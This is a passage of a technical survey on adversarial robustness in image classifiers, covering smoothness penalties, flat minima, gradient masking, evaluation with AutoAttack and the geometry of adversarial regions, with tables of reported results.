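| Normal | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slope penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The slope penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the usual budget and took 63% as long per batch. Doubling the number of attack steps made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a budget of 8/255, the slope penalty reached 39.6% robust accuracy and adversarial training reached 42.1%, but the slope penalty's clean accuracy was 8 points higher.

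The shortfall grows with the attack budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. Curvature away from the images may explain this. At the images, the two robust networks were almost equally smooth, with an average gradient length of 0.31 for both and normalised curvatures of 2.15 and 2.17, compared with around 10,000 for the normally trained network. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from an image towards its adversarial version, the curvature of the slope-penalised network rose much more than that of the adversarially trained one. So two networks can be equally smooth at the data points and still differ in robustness, because an attacker can move as far from those points as the budget allows.

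### Why the slope penalty needs a smooth activation

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also explained why earlier slope penalties had done badly. They took a ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU activations with one of two smooth alternatives, GELU or SiLU, and trained each version in both ways. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Slope penalty | Adversarial training |
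|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Changing the activation added one or two points with adversarial training but about 23 with the slope penalty. To lower a slope, training has to calculate how the slope changes when the weights change slightly. In a ReLU network, part of that change is a sudden jump when a neuron switches on or off. The derivative does not include this jump, so gradient descent may fail to reduce the penalty.

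Training also collapsed on smooth networks when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an optimiser that does not adapt its step sizes, or started with too high a learning rate. The weak early results were therefore partly due to poor optimisation, and they do not show that small slopes are useless.

### Less curvature in the activation is not always better

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) tested whether smooth activations with less curvature make models more robust. They used the Swish function, x · sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2. Swish is almost straight when β is small and resembles ReLU when β is large. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each β and measured robust accuracy with twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

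| β | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Lower curvature shrank the gap between training and test accuracy from 38.6 points to 1.8, entirely because training accuracy fell. Test accuracy also fell.

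Training for longer rarely hurts an ordinary model's accuracy on new images, but adversarial training usually leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls, even as it keeps rising on training images. Singla and colleagues' ReLU network peaked at 51.1% and ended at 49.3%, while their SiLU network (Swish with β = 1) peaked at 49.4% and ended at 48.9%. SiLU reduced the decline from 1.8 points to 0.5 but lowered the peak. It helped more on CIFAR-100, where the two networks had almost equal peaks and SiLU ended 5.5 points ahead.

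They also measured the input surface and found that less curved activations gave smaller Hessian eigenvalues. SiLU was the least curved of the four smooth activations in their main comparison, but it had the lowest CIFAR-10 peak. This shows that a network can have a smoother input surface without being more robust. It doesn't show that extra smoothness is harmful, because the four peaks were within a point of each other.

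These results agree with Yu and colleagues (2026), who found that robustness is highest when the activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. For Singla and colleagues' best Swish, it is 5. With a stronger training method, Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack using a tuned Swish whose largest second derivative was 7, compared with 51.4% using ReLU and 48.1% using ordinary Swish. They argue that too little curvature leaves a network too close to linear to fit the data, while too much sharpens the weight loss surface.

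The first half of the explanation is well supported, because clean accuracy also drops when the activation is nearly straight. The second half is less certain. Yu and colleagues found that weight curvature was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10, but they measured it on normally trained networks, whereas the robustness results come from adversarially trained ones. The largest second derivative also cannot fully explain the results. It is 2 for both x · tanh(x) and Swish with β = 4, but in Singla and colleagues' tests the gap between training and test images was 45 points for x · tanh(x) and 33 for Swish.

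### How the input surface roughens during training

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, traced robust overfitting to the input loss surface. Adversarial training reduces both the clean loss and the extra loss that the attack adds. Reducing the clean loss tends to steepen the surface, while training on effective adversarial examples flattens it. As training continues, curvature rises and the training attack finds changes that do less damage. The flattening effect then weakens, so slopes grow and overfitting gets worse. Li and Spratling reduced overfitting by penalising slopes, or by subtracting the clean loss from the training objective. The second result is good evidence for their explanation, because subtracting the clean loss removes the supposed cause without adding a smoothness penalty.

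Averages can hide large differences between images. In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, Li and Spratling (2025) examined each training image separately in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Attacks within the budget still fooled the network on about 20% of the images, and on about 5% they needed only a third of the budget. But about half the images withstood twice the budget, and for 14%, no perturbation along the attack's direction could change the network's answer, however large. Training can reduce the average loss even if the surface becomes steeper around some images, as long as it becomes much flatter around others.

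To test whether this unevenness matters, they trained the network further with a penalty on how much an attack could change the logits for the most vulnerable 10% of images in each batch. As they strengthened the penalty, vulnerability became more even and robust accuracy on test images rose, but clean accuracy fell.

### Flattening the weight surface

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation* extended adversarial training to perturb the weights as well as the images. Each round finds adversarial images as usual, then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on those images. The limit on the shift is proportional to the size of each layer's weights. The method then computes the update at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. Training therefore favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss under attack.

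Finding weights in a flat region of the loss surface might help because training and test images give slightly different surfaces. Weights at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training surface may lie on a steep slope of the test surface, while in a wide valley a small mismatch between the surfaces does little harm.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness in many CIFAR-10 networks. They randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half the norm of those weights, then attacked the images again. Across the networks, the average rise in loss under attack had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack at the original weights. The correlation was only 0.54 when they searched for the worst weight change instead. This counts against the rationale for adversarial weight perturbation, which is designed to protect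 against the worst change.

They measured each change relative to the size of the layer because other measures can be misleading. For example, rescaling one network's weights changed its largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling, without affecting its robustness.

The correlation of 0.85 does not show that flatness causes robustness. The table lists some of the networks, all adversarially trained at 8/255. Sharpness here is the average rise in loss after a random weight change. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training and at the best point during training.

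| Added to adversarial training | Sharpness | Robust accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Random label noise | 0.33 | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| Automatic image augmentation | 0.49 | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

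Adversarial weight perturbation adds 8.5 points at the end of training. If we stop each network at its best checkpoint, the gain is only 1.0 point, or ten images in a test of 1,000. Its main benefit in this experiment was to prevent robust overfitting, and stopping early achieves most of that without perturbing the weights.

Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, produced the flattest network in the table, but at its best this network was 2.3 points less robust than one from plain adversarial training. The network trained with extra images was slightly sharper and 8 points more robust. In most rows, the added method also changes the images or labels that the network learns from, so flatness may be a result of better training rather than its cause.

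Sharpness-aware minimisation is the equivalent method for ordinary training. It shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on clean images, computes the update there and applies it to the original weights. Because it uses no adversarial images, it flattens the clean loss and not the loss under attack. Stutz and colleagues warn against expecting a model with a flat clean loss to be robust. The method would give some protection in a linear model, where changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the input, but this equivalence is not exact in deep networks.

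### Smoothing one surface can roughen the other

The gradient with respect to the weights can jump when a slight change in the weights moves the worst permitted input a long way. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that this makes the loss surface over the weights jagged, and that a larger perturbation budget allows larger jumps. Zhong and colleagues derived the same result for attacks that change a few pixels, where the loss is continuous but its gradient may not be.

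In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) objected that the argument only limits how far the worst input can move and ignores how it depends on the weights. If the worst input moves in proportion to the change in the weights, the surface is still smooth. They worked out this dependence exactly for linear classifiers and found that whether the surface is smooth depends on the norm.

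Suppose the two-weight logistic model has weights (10, 0.01), and the second weight changes to −0.01. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.15, the worst attack always changes the second input by the full 0.15, in a direction set by the sign of the weight, so it jumps from −0.15 to +0.15. Under an L2 budget of the same size, the change to that input moves only from about −0.00015 to +0.00015. Kanai and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, the loss under an L2 attack is smooth as long as the weight vector stays away from zero, while the loss under an L-infinity attack is smooth only while no weight changes sign.

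For deep networks, their analysis implies that a flatter input surface can make the weight surface rougher. Suppose the worst input is at a peak of the loss inside the budget, and a change in the weights tilts the surface slightly. The worst input then moves, and it moves further if the peak is flatter. A tilt of slope 1 moves a peak of curvature 20 by 0.05, but it would move a peak of curvature 0.5 by 2 unless the peak reached the edge of the budget first.

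This conclusion comes from an upper bound, not a measurement, so it shows only that a conflict is possible. Kanai and colleagues recommend Entropy-SGD as a remedy and report that it speeds up adversarial training and improves robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues' results support the accuracy gain at the end of training, but not at the best checkpoint.

### Training on an upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, smooth the input surface by replacing the loss on adversarial examples with an upper bound. Let f be the logits for the clean image and Δ the amount by which the attack changes them. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and its curvature with respect to them is never more than ½, so

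ℓ(f + Δ) ≤ ℓ(f) + Δ·∇ℓ(f) + ¼‖Δ‖²

where ∇ℓ(f) is the gradient with respect to the logits. Take logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, and suppose an attack on a cat picture changes them to 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The clean loss is 0.41, the second term is 0.29 and the third is 0.125, so the bound is 0.82. The true loss under attack is 0.80. Minimising the bound lowers the clean loss and also penalises any large movement of the logits, including movements that the attack does not yet exploit.

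They added the bound to nine existing training methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With ten-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.2%. Several faster methods that use one-step attacks gained between 1.4 and 4.3 points, and two hardly changed. Networks trained with the bound generally had smaller input curvature, averaged over 1,000 test images.

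One method, which starts its one-step attack from a random point, fell from 43.3% to 38.5% robust accuracy with the bound. You and Lee suggest that the attack finds poor adversarial examples, so the bound smooths the surface around points that don't matter. The gains elsewhere are modest, and TRADES reached 50.2% on the same network without the bound.

### What else changes along with smoothness

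None of these experiments changes only smoothness. CURE and the slope penalty come closest, because they use the same images and network as normal training and never train on attacked images. They raise robust accuracy from zero to between 36% and 52%, which is strong evidence that training for smoothness can cause robustness. But they also reduce clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points, so the resulting networks differ from normally trained ones in more than smoothness.

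Confidence is the hardest thing to separate from smoothness. Halving both weights of the two-weight model, to (5, −4), lowers CURE's penalty from 8.6 to 0.9 and normalised curvature from 11 to 4.6. The model still gives the same answer to every input, and the shortest change to the input that changes its answer is still 0.14. The model is only less confident, which raises its loss on the clean input from 0.15 to 0.34. A smaller penalty or lower curvature is therefore not evidence of robustness in itself. However, lower confidence cannot explain the gains in robust accuracy, because scaling the logits doesn't change any answers.

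A penalty that constrains the pattern of a network's gradients, but not their size, can also produce robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used such a penalty to concentrate the gradients of a Swin Transformer's logits on the edges of objects in the picture, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 35.0%. The gradients may have shrunk as a by-product, but the result still suggests that robustness depends on which parts of the picture the network is sensitive to, as well as how sensitive it is.

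### Data and size on the leaderboard

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of RobustBench entries classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack, while the ResNet-18 networks above reach about 50%. The smoothing methods that improve on adversarial training usually add one to four percentage points, so smoothing penalties cannot account for most of the difference.

Extra data can improve robustness more than smoothing does. Li and Spratling describe additional images, real or synthetic, as necessary for the best results. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment, extra unlabelled images added 5.7 points at the best checkpoint, nearly six times as much as adversarial weight perturbation. Model size also helps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took two adversarially trained Swin Transformers by the same research group from RobustBench. The larger scored 59.6% on ImageNet, compared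 with 56.2% for the smaller.

Smoothness increases along with these gains. The larger Swin Transformer also had a smaller average input gradient, and the RobustBench models that Stutz and colleagues tested were both flatter in the weights and more robust than their own models. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so we cannot tell from a leaderboard how much of their robustness comes from smoothness.

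## Can a surface look smooth while the model stays easy to fool?

Yes, it can. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant makes the loss almost flat around most inputs that the network classifies correctly. The predicted labels stay the same, however, so every adversarial example still works. Gradient attacks then have no slope to follow, so a test that relies on them overstates the network's robustness. This is the simplest form of gradient masking, and it has misled researchers who did not intend to mask gradients.

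### How larger logits hide the slope

In a two-class model, the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's. The probability of the wrong class is 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.12 when the margin is 2. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the margin to 20 and cuts that probability to about two in a billion. This scaling doesn't change which logit is larger at any input, so the model's predictions stay the same, and so does the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

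The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓℓ = −(probability of the wrong class) · ∇ₓm

Take a two-class model and an input with a logit margin of m = 2. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes ∇ₓm ten times longer but makes the probability of the wrong class about 58 million times smaller. The loss gradient is the product of the two, so it shrinks by a factor of about 6 million. At the decision boundary the probability is always one half, so the loss gradient there becomes ten times longer. The rescaling therefore flattens the loss surface around the input and steepens it at the boundary.

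The table shows what happens to the two-weight logistic model at the input (0.5, 0.4) when its weights grow from (10, −8) to (100, −80).

| Measurement | Original | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input gradient | 1.8 | 0.000002 |
| Largest input curvature | 20 | 0.00025 |
| Normalised curvature (curvature ÷ gradient) | 11 | 128 |
| Largest departure from a straight line, ε = 0.15 | 0.71 | 9.0 |
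| Shortest L2 change that flips the answer | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gradient and curvature nearly vanish, but the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. Normalised curvature rises because the gradient shrinks faster than the curvature. The loss also departs further from a straight line because the perturbation budget extends past the point where the loss rises sharply.

FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so in principle a tiny gradient is enough. In practice, rounding can turn a tiny gradient into zero. The enlarged model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999985, which the usual 32-bit number format stores as exactly 1. A program that computes the gradient from this stored value gets zero in every direction, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

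Ordinary networks have a milder version of this shape. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it and found that the logits change almost linearly. The probabilities therefore form an S-curve that is flat near the image and steep near the decision boundary. For an attack objective based on cross-entropy, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, about half a million times larger.

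### An undefended network that passes the test

Walter and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in a normally trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights of the layer that produces the logits by factors from 1 to 100, then attacked each version using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 0% for the original network to 93%, the same as its clean accuracy, with a factor of 100. But every adversarial example found on the original network also fooled the scaled networks, as expected from the arithmetic.

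Relative sharpness is the curvature with respect to the last layer's weights, multiplied by the squared size of those weights. This multiplication corrects for enlarging one layer and shrinking the next, but not for larger logits. As the factor scaling the logits grew, relative sharpness fell and measured robust accuracy rose. A researcher who plotted one against the other would see a strong link between flatness and robustness, even though all the networks are equally easy to fool.

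The paper's appendix explains why such corrections fail. At a correctly classified input, the Hessian shrinks exponentially as the logits grow, while the weights grow only in proportion to the logits, so multiplying the Hessian by any fixed power of the weights cannot offset the shrinkage. The attack fails because the surface has no slope. Walter and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of curvature, which is not quite right, since a gradient attack works perfectly on a surface that slopes without curving.

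### Defensive distillation

An early defence enlarged the logits unintentionally. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network on the probabilities that another network of the same design had assigned to each image. Both networks divided their logits by a constant called the temperature during training, but the second network ran without the division afterwards. On one network, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to gradients that were smaller by a factor of 10³⁰.

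Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the distilled network had learned to cancel the division of its logits by the temperature. With a temperature of 100, the summed size of its logits on handwritten digits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. They divided the logits by 100 again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. With these changes, the attack got the network to output a wrong label of their choice for 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for the distilled network, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network easier to fool, but there is no sign that it helped.

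### Seven defences out of nine

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine came with claims of robustness against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. The two defences they could not weaken were both forms of adversarial training.

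They found three kinds of fault and a way around each:

- Some defences included a step with no usable derivative. The attacker runs this step as usual, but substitutes the derivative of a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.
- Some added randomness, so each gradient described a slightly different network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some passed the image through a long loop of computations, along which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

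One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Together with adversarial training, it reached 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack they had built for it. But adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker who cannot see a network should not do better than one who can, so this suggested that the white-box attack was failing. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps when computing gradients and reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

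From such cases they drew up five signs of masking:

1. A one-step attack fools the network more often than a many-step attack.
2. An attack that cannot use the network's gradients does better than one that can.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

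The scaled ResNet-18 shows the second sign clearly. A network that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients, as Athalye and colleagues warned. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless come to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise.

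### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that results would no longer depend on how carefully each research group tuned its own attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a network as robust on an image only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

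−(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, this is −1/2. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves it unchanged but reduces cross-entropy from 0.41 to 0.00005. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

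Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. The exception was the network that Qin and colleagues trained with their local linearity penalty. The two CURE networks lost less than 3 points each.

The table shows why testing with a single attack is not enough. It compares the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with networks by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

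| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

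On the Atzmon network, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective. The network's published figure was nearly right, so its designers had evidently used a better test than PGD on the unscaled logits. On the Xiao network, the gradient-free attack did best, and FAB did not fool the network on any image.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench therefore lists each model's best known accuracy under any attack next to its AutoAttack accuracy.

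### Training that defeats only its own attack

Large logits flatten the surface around the image, whereas adversarial training with a one-step attack can leave it rough throughout the budget except at the point where the training attack lands. Wong and colleagues (2020) identified this failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, while looking for a substitute for PGD training that takes less compute. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. Clean accuracy barely drops, so testing on clean images does not reveal the problem.

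*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) mapped the distorted loss surface. FGSM always moves every colour value by the same amount, so the network can lower its training loss by correcting its answers only at that distance. The researchers attacked a network that had failed in this way, using FGSM steps of other sizes. A step of 2/255 reduced its accuracy sharply, but a step of 6/255 did not. Even a step of 6/255 in the opposite direction, which ought to lower the loss, reduced accuracy a lot. Along the attack direction, then, the loss rises and falls again before the distance used in training, and PGD can stop at the peak because it takes smaller steps.

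The remedies either vary the attack or make the loss surface more linear. Wong and colleagues started each one-step attack from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) added a penalty that aligns the gradients at different points within the perturbation budget. *SORA* uses larger attack steps when the surface is closer to linear.

Teymourian and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They use the cosine similarity between the gradient where the attack starts and the gradient where it ends, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In one training run on CIFAR-10, this similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. In this case, measuring smoothness gave a better warning than the attack used in training. The result fits Qin and colleagues' finding that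 training with too few attack steps makes the surface jagged.

But a model can have aligned gradients and still be easy to fool. The gradient of the two-weight model points the same way at every input, so the cosine similarity between its gradients at any two inputs is always 1, yet a small change to the input still fools it.

### Similar loss curves at one budget

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the course of a PGD attack shows how robust a network is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a network with only two convolutional layers. Durgule trained the network normally and on adversarial examples with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, then recorded the loss and gradients over 20 attack steps.

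The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. But at a perturbation budget of 0.2, one classified 8.4% of images correctly and the other 68.2%. Durgule concludes that average loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks were almost equally robust, at 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar curves. The result does show that a low loss under attack at one budget is weak evidence about what happens at twice that budget.

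At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. This suggests that gradient alignment is a poor way to rank networks by robustness. However, poor alignment can also be a symptom of gradient masking, and Durgule tested only with PGD, so part of the 68.2% may not be real robustness. The study also has a single author and covers one small network on one easy dataset.

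### Which measurements count as evidence

A small gradient or Hessian at the data points does not by itself show that a network is robust, because multiplying the logits by a constant produces both. A fair comparison between networks has to remove the effect of scale, for example by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, as in the Lipschitz bound. In a deep network, the result only estimates the distance to the boundary, because the slope of the margin can change along the way. Normalised curvature also reveals enlarged logits, but it can make a network look better when it is only less confident.

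The largest departure from a straight line covers the whole budget, but researchers estimate it with a gradient search, which can get stuck on the same plateau as an attack. On the scaled ResNet-18, the search would start where the gradient is zero and find an almost perfectly straight surface. Measuring the departure at adversarial examples found on the unscaled network would reveal the steep rise in loss.

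Smoothness is evidence of robustness only if the network also withstands attacks that work despite masked gradients. The tests should include at least AutoAttack and adversarial examples transferred from other networks, including an undefended version of the same network. The attacker should also raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero, to confirm that the attack works at all. Athalye and colleagues also recommend an attack designed specifically against the defence by someone who knows how it works. Penalties on slope, curvature and departure from linearity have kept most of their robustness gains under AutoAttack, so the smoothness they produce is a plausible explanation for those gains.

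A successful attack proves that a model can be fooled, even if its loss surface looks smooth, because anyone can run the altered image through the network and see the wrong answer. If an attack fails, we need to know why before we can conclude anything from it.

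## How large are the regions of adversarial inputs?

Adversarial inputs fill only a tiny share of the space around an image, but they extend in many independent directions. On handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular steps of the same length each caused a simple network to misclassify the image. Smoothing the input loss surface lowers that number, but not to zero. The evidence leans towards these inputs forming a few large regions rather than many small ones, but this is less clear.

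### From pockets to regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. Some early sceptics even thought they were isolated points, which would matter little in practice because an attacker would need to know the network exactly to find one.

The original experiments already suggested that adversarial inputs fill regions rather than isolated points. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples against one digit classifier and tested them on another with smaller layers. The second classifier made no mistakes on the unaltered training images, but the altered ones fooled it 20.3% of the time. Random noise 1.5 times as strong never fooled it. Two networks with different weights would be unlikely to share isolated points, but they could easily share parts of a large region.

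By 2016, Goodfellow and colleagues, and then Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, had described adversarial inputs as filling large contiguous regions of at least two dimensions rather than pockets, according to *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017).

A region can be large and still be almost impossible to hit by chance. For the earlier CIFAR-10 image, whose 3,072 slopes all have size 0.01, the best attack within 8/255 raises the loss by 0.96, while a random change typically moves it by about 0.02. If the surface is straight and the model errs once the loss has risen by 0.5, the attacker can move any 700 of the values in the wrong direction and still succeed, so an enormous variety of attacks work. They form one connected region, because they are all the permitted changes on the far side of a flat boundary. But a random change has practically no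 chance of raising the loss by 0.5.

### Adding noise to adversarial images

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added random noise to adversarial images to test whether such images are isolated. The classifiers were logistic regression and a convolutional network for handwritten digits, and OverFeat, a network for ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with an optimiser that looked for the smallest change leading to a chosen wrong label. They then added noise to each image 100 times at each of several strengths, with variances from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change, and recorded the new labels.

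Tabacof and Valle found that adversarial images mostly kept their wrong labels under weak noise. Moving all of them out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the change that had put them there, especially on ImageNet. The adversarial regions were therefore not isolated points, though adversarial images were less stable under noise than the original, correctly classified images.

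The averages combine very different results for individual images. For an ImageNet image, either nearly all of the 100 noisy copies kept the label or nearly all lost it. Noise with more extreme values, drawn from the same distribution as the adversarial changes, changed the label of more ImageNet images than Gaussian noise of equal variance. For digits, the type of noise made little difference.

These results are weaker evidence about the width of the regions than they seem. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, including the direction back to the correct class. OverFeat's input has 146,523 numbers, so noise of the same length as the adversarial change typically moves the image only 1/383 of that length towards or away from a flat boundary. An adversarial image just past the boundary can therefore stay misclassified under strong noise.

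### Counting the directions that fool a network

Tramèr and colleagues measured the regions more directly, by counting how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a network on the same image. They start from a linear approximation of the loss. Under this approximation, a perturbation r whose length equals the L2 budget ε fools the network if r·g is at least γ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and γ is the rise in loss that causes an error.

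The number of perpendicular perturbations that can satisfy this condition has a simple limit. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of g along perpendicular directions add up to no more than ‖g‖². Each working direction needs a component of at least γ/ε. If there are k of them, k(γ/ε)² cannot exceed ‖g‖², so

k ≤ (ε‖g‖/γ)²

The attacker can reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number and capped at the number of input dimensions, by choosing k perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the gradient. The gradient then has a component of ‖g‖/√k along each direction, which is enough to raise the loss by the necessary amount. If a step along the gradient would raise the loss by five times that amount, there are 25 such directions.

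The paper inverts the ratio when it applies this result, and the next sentence repeats the error by saying that the count grows with γ and shrinks with ε. The formula above is the one given in the lemma and its proof.

The formula implies that adversarial regions shrink as the input loss surface becomes smoother. Halving the length of the gradient, with γ and ε unchanged, cuts the number of perpendicular fooling directions to a quarter. On a linear loss surface, γ/‖g‖ is also the distance to the decision boundary, so the number of directions is the square of the ratio of the budget ε to that distance. An attacker has one direction when the budget just reaches the boundary and four when it is twice the distance.

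A smaller gradient indicates a smaller adversarial region only if the gradient shrank because the decision boundary moved away. If it shrank only because the logits grew, the formula gives fewer fooling directions, or none, even though the adversarial region is as large as before.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits with a large L2 budget of 5, enough to change all 784 pixels by 18% of their range. They built the perturbations on one network and also tested them on a second network with a different design. The last two columns of the table show how often a random mixture of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled each network.

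| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures, first | Random mixtures, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, the fully connected network had more than 200 fooling directions. The 99% success rate shows that the space between these directions is adversarial too, so the method found a solid region rather than separate spikes. On a linear loss surface, reversing a perturbation reverses its effect on the loss. The fooling inputs should therefore form something like a cone around the gradient, and adding the directions together with positive weights should also fool the network.

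Other search methods found far fewer directions. A method that accounted for the curvature of the loss found only one per image, because the best perturbation perpendicular to the gradient did not fool the network. Another method, which searched only the region around each image where the network is exactly linear, found between two and three directions on average, and its perturbations rarely fooled the second network.

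Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern outside images, in networks that detect Android malware from 1,000 yes-or-no features of a program. They found an average of 42 non-overlapping sets of at most ten features that fooled one network when flipped, and 22 of these sets also fooled another network. Flipping ten features at random had no such effect. They did not check that every altered program would still work as malware.

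### Why different networks share the same regions

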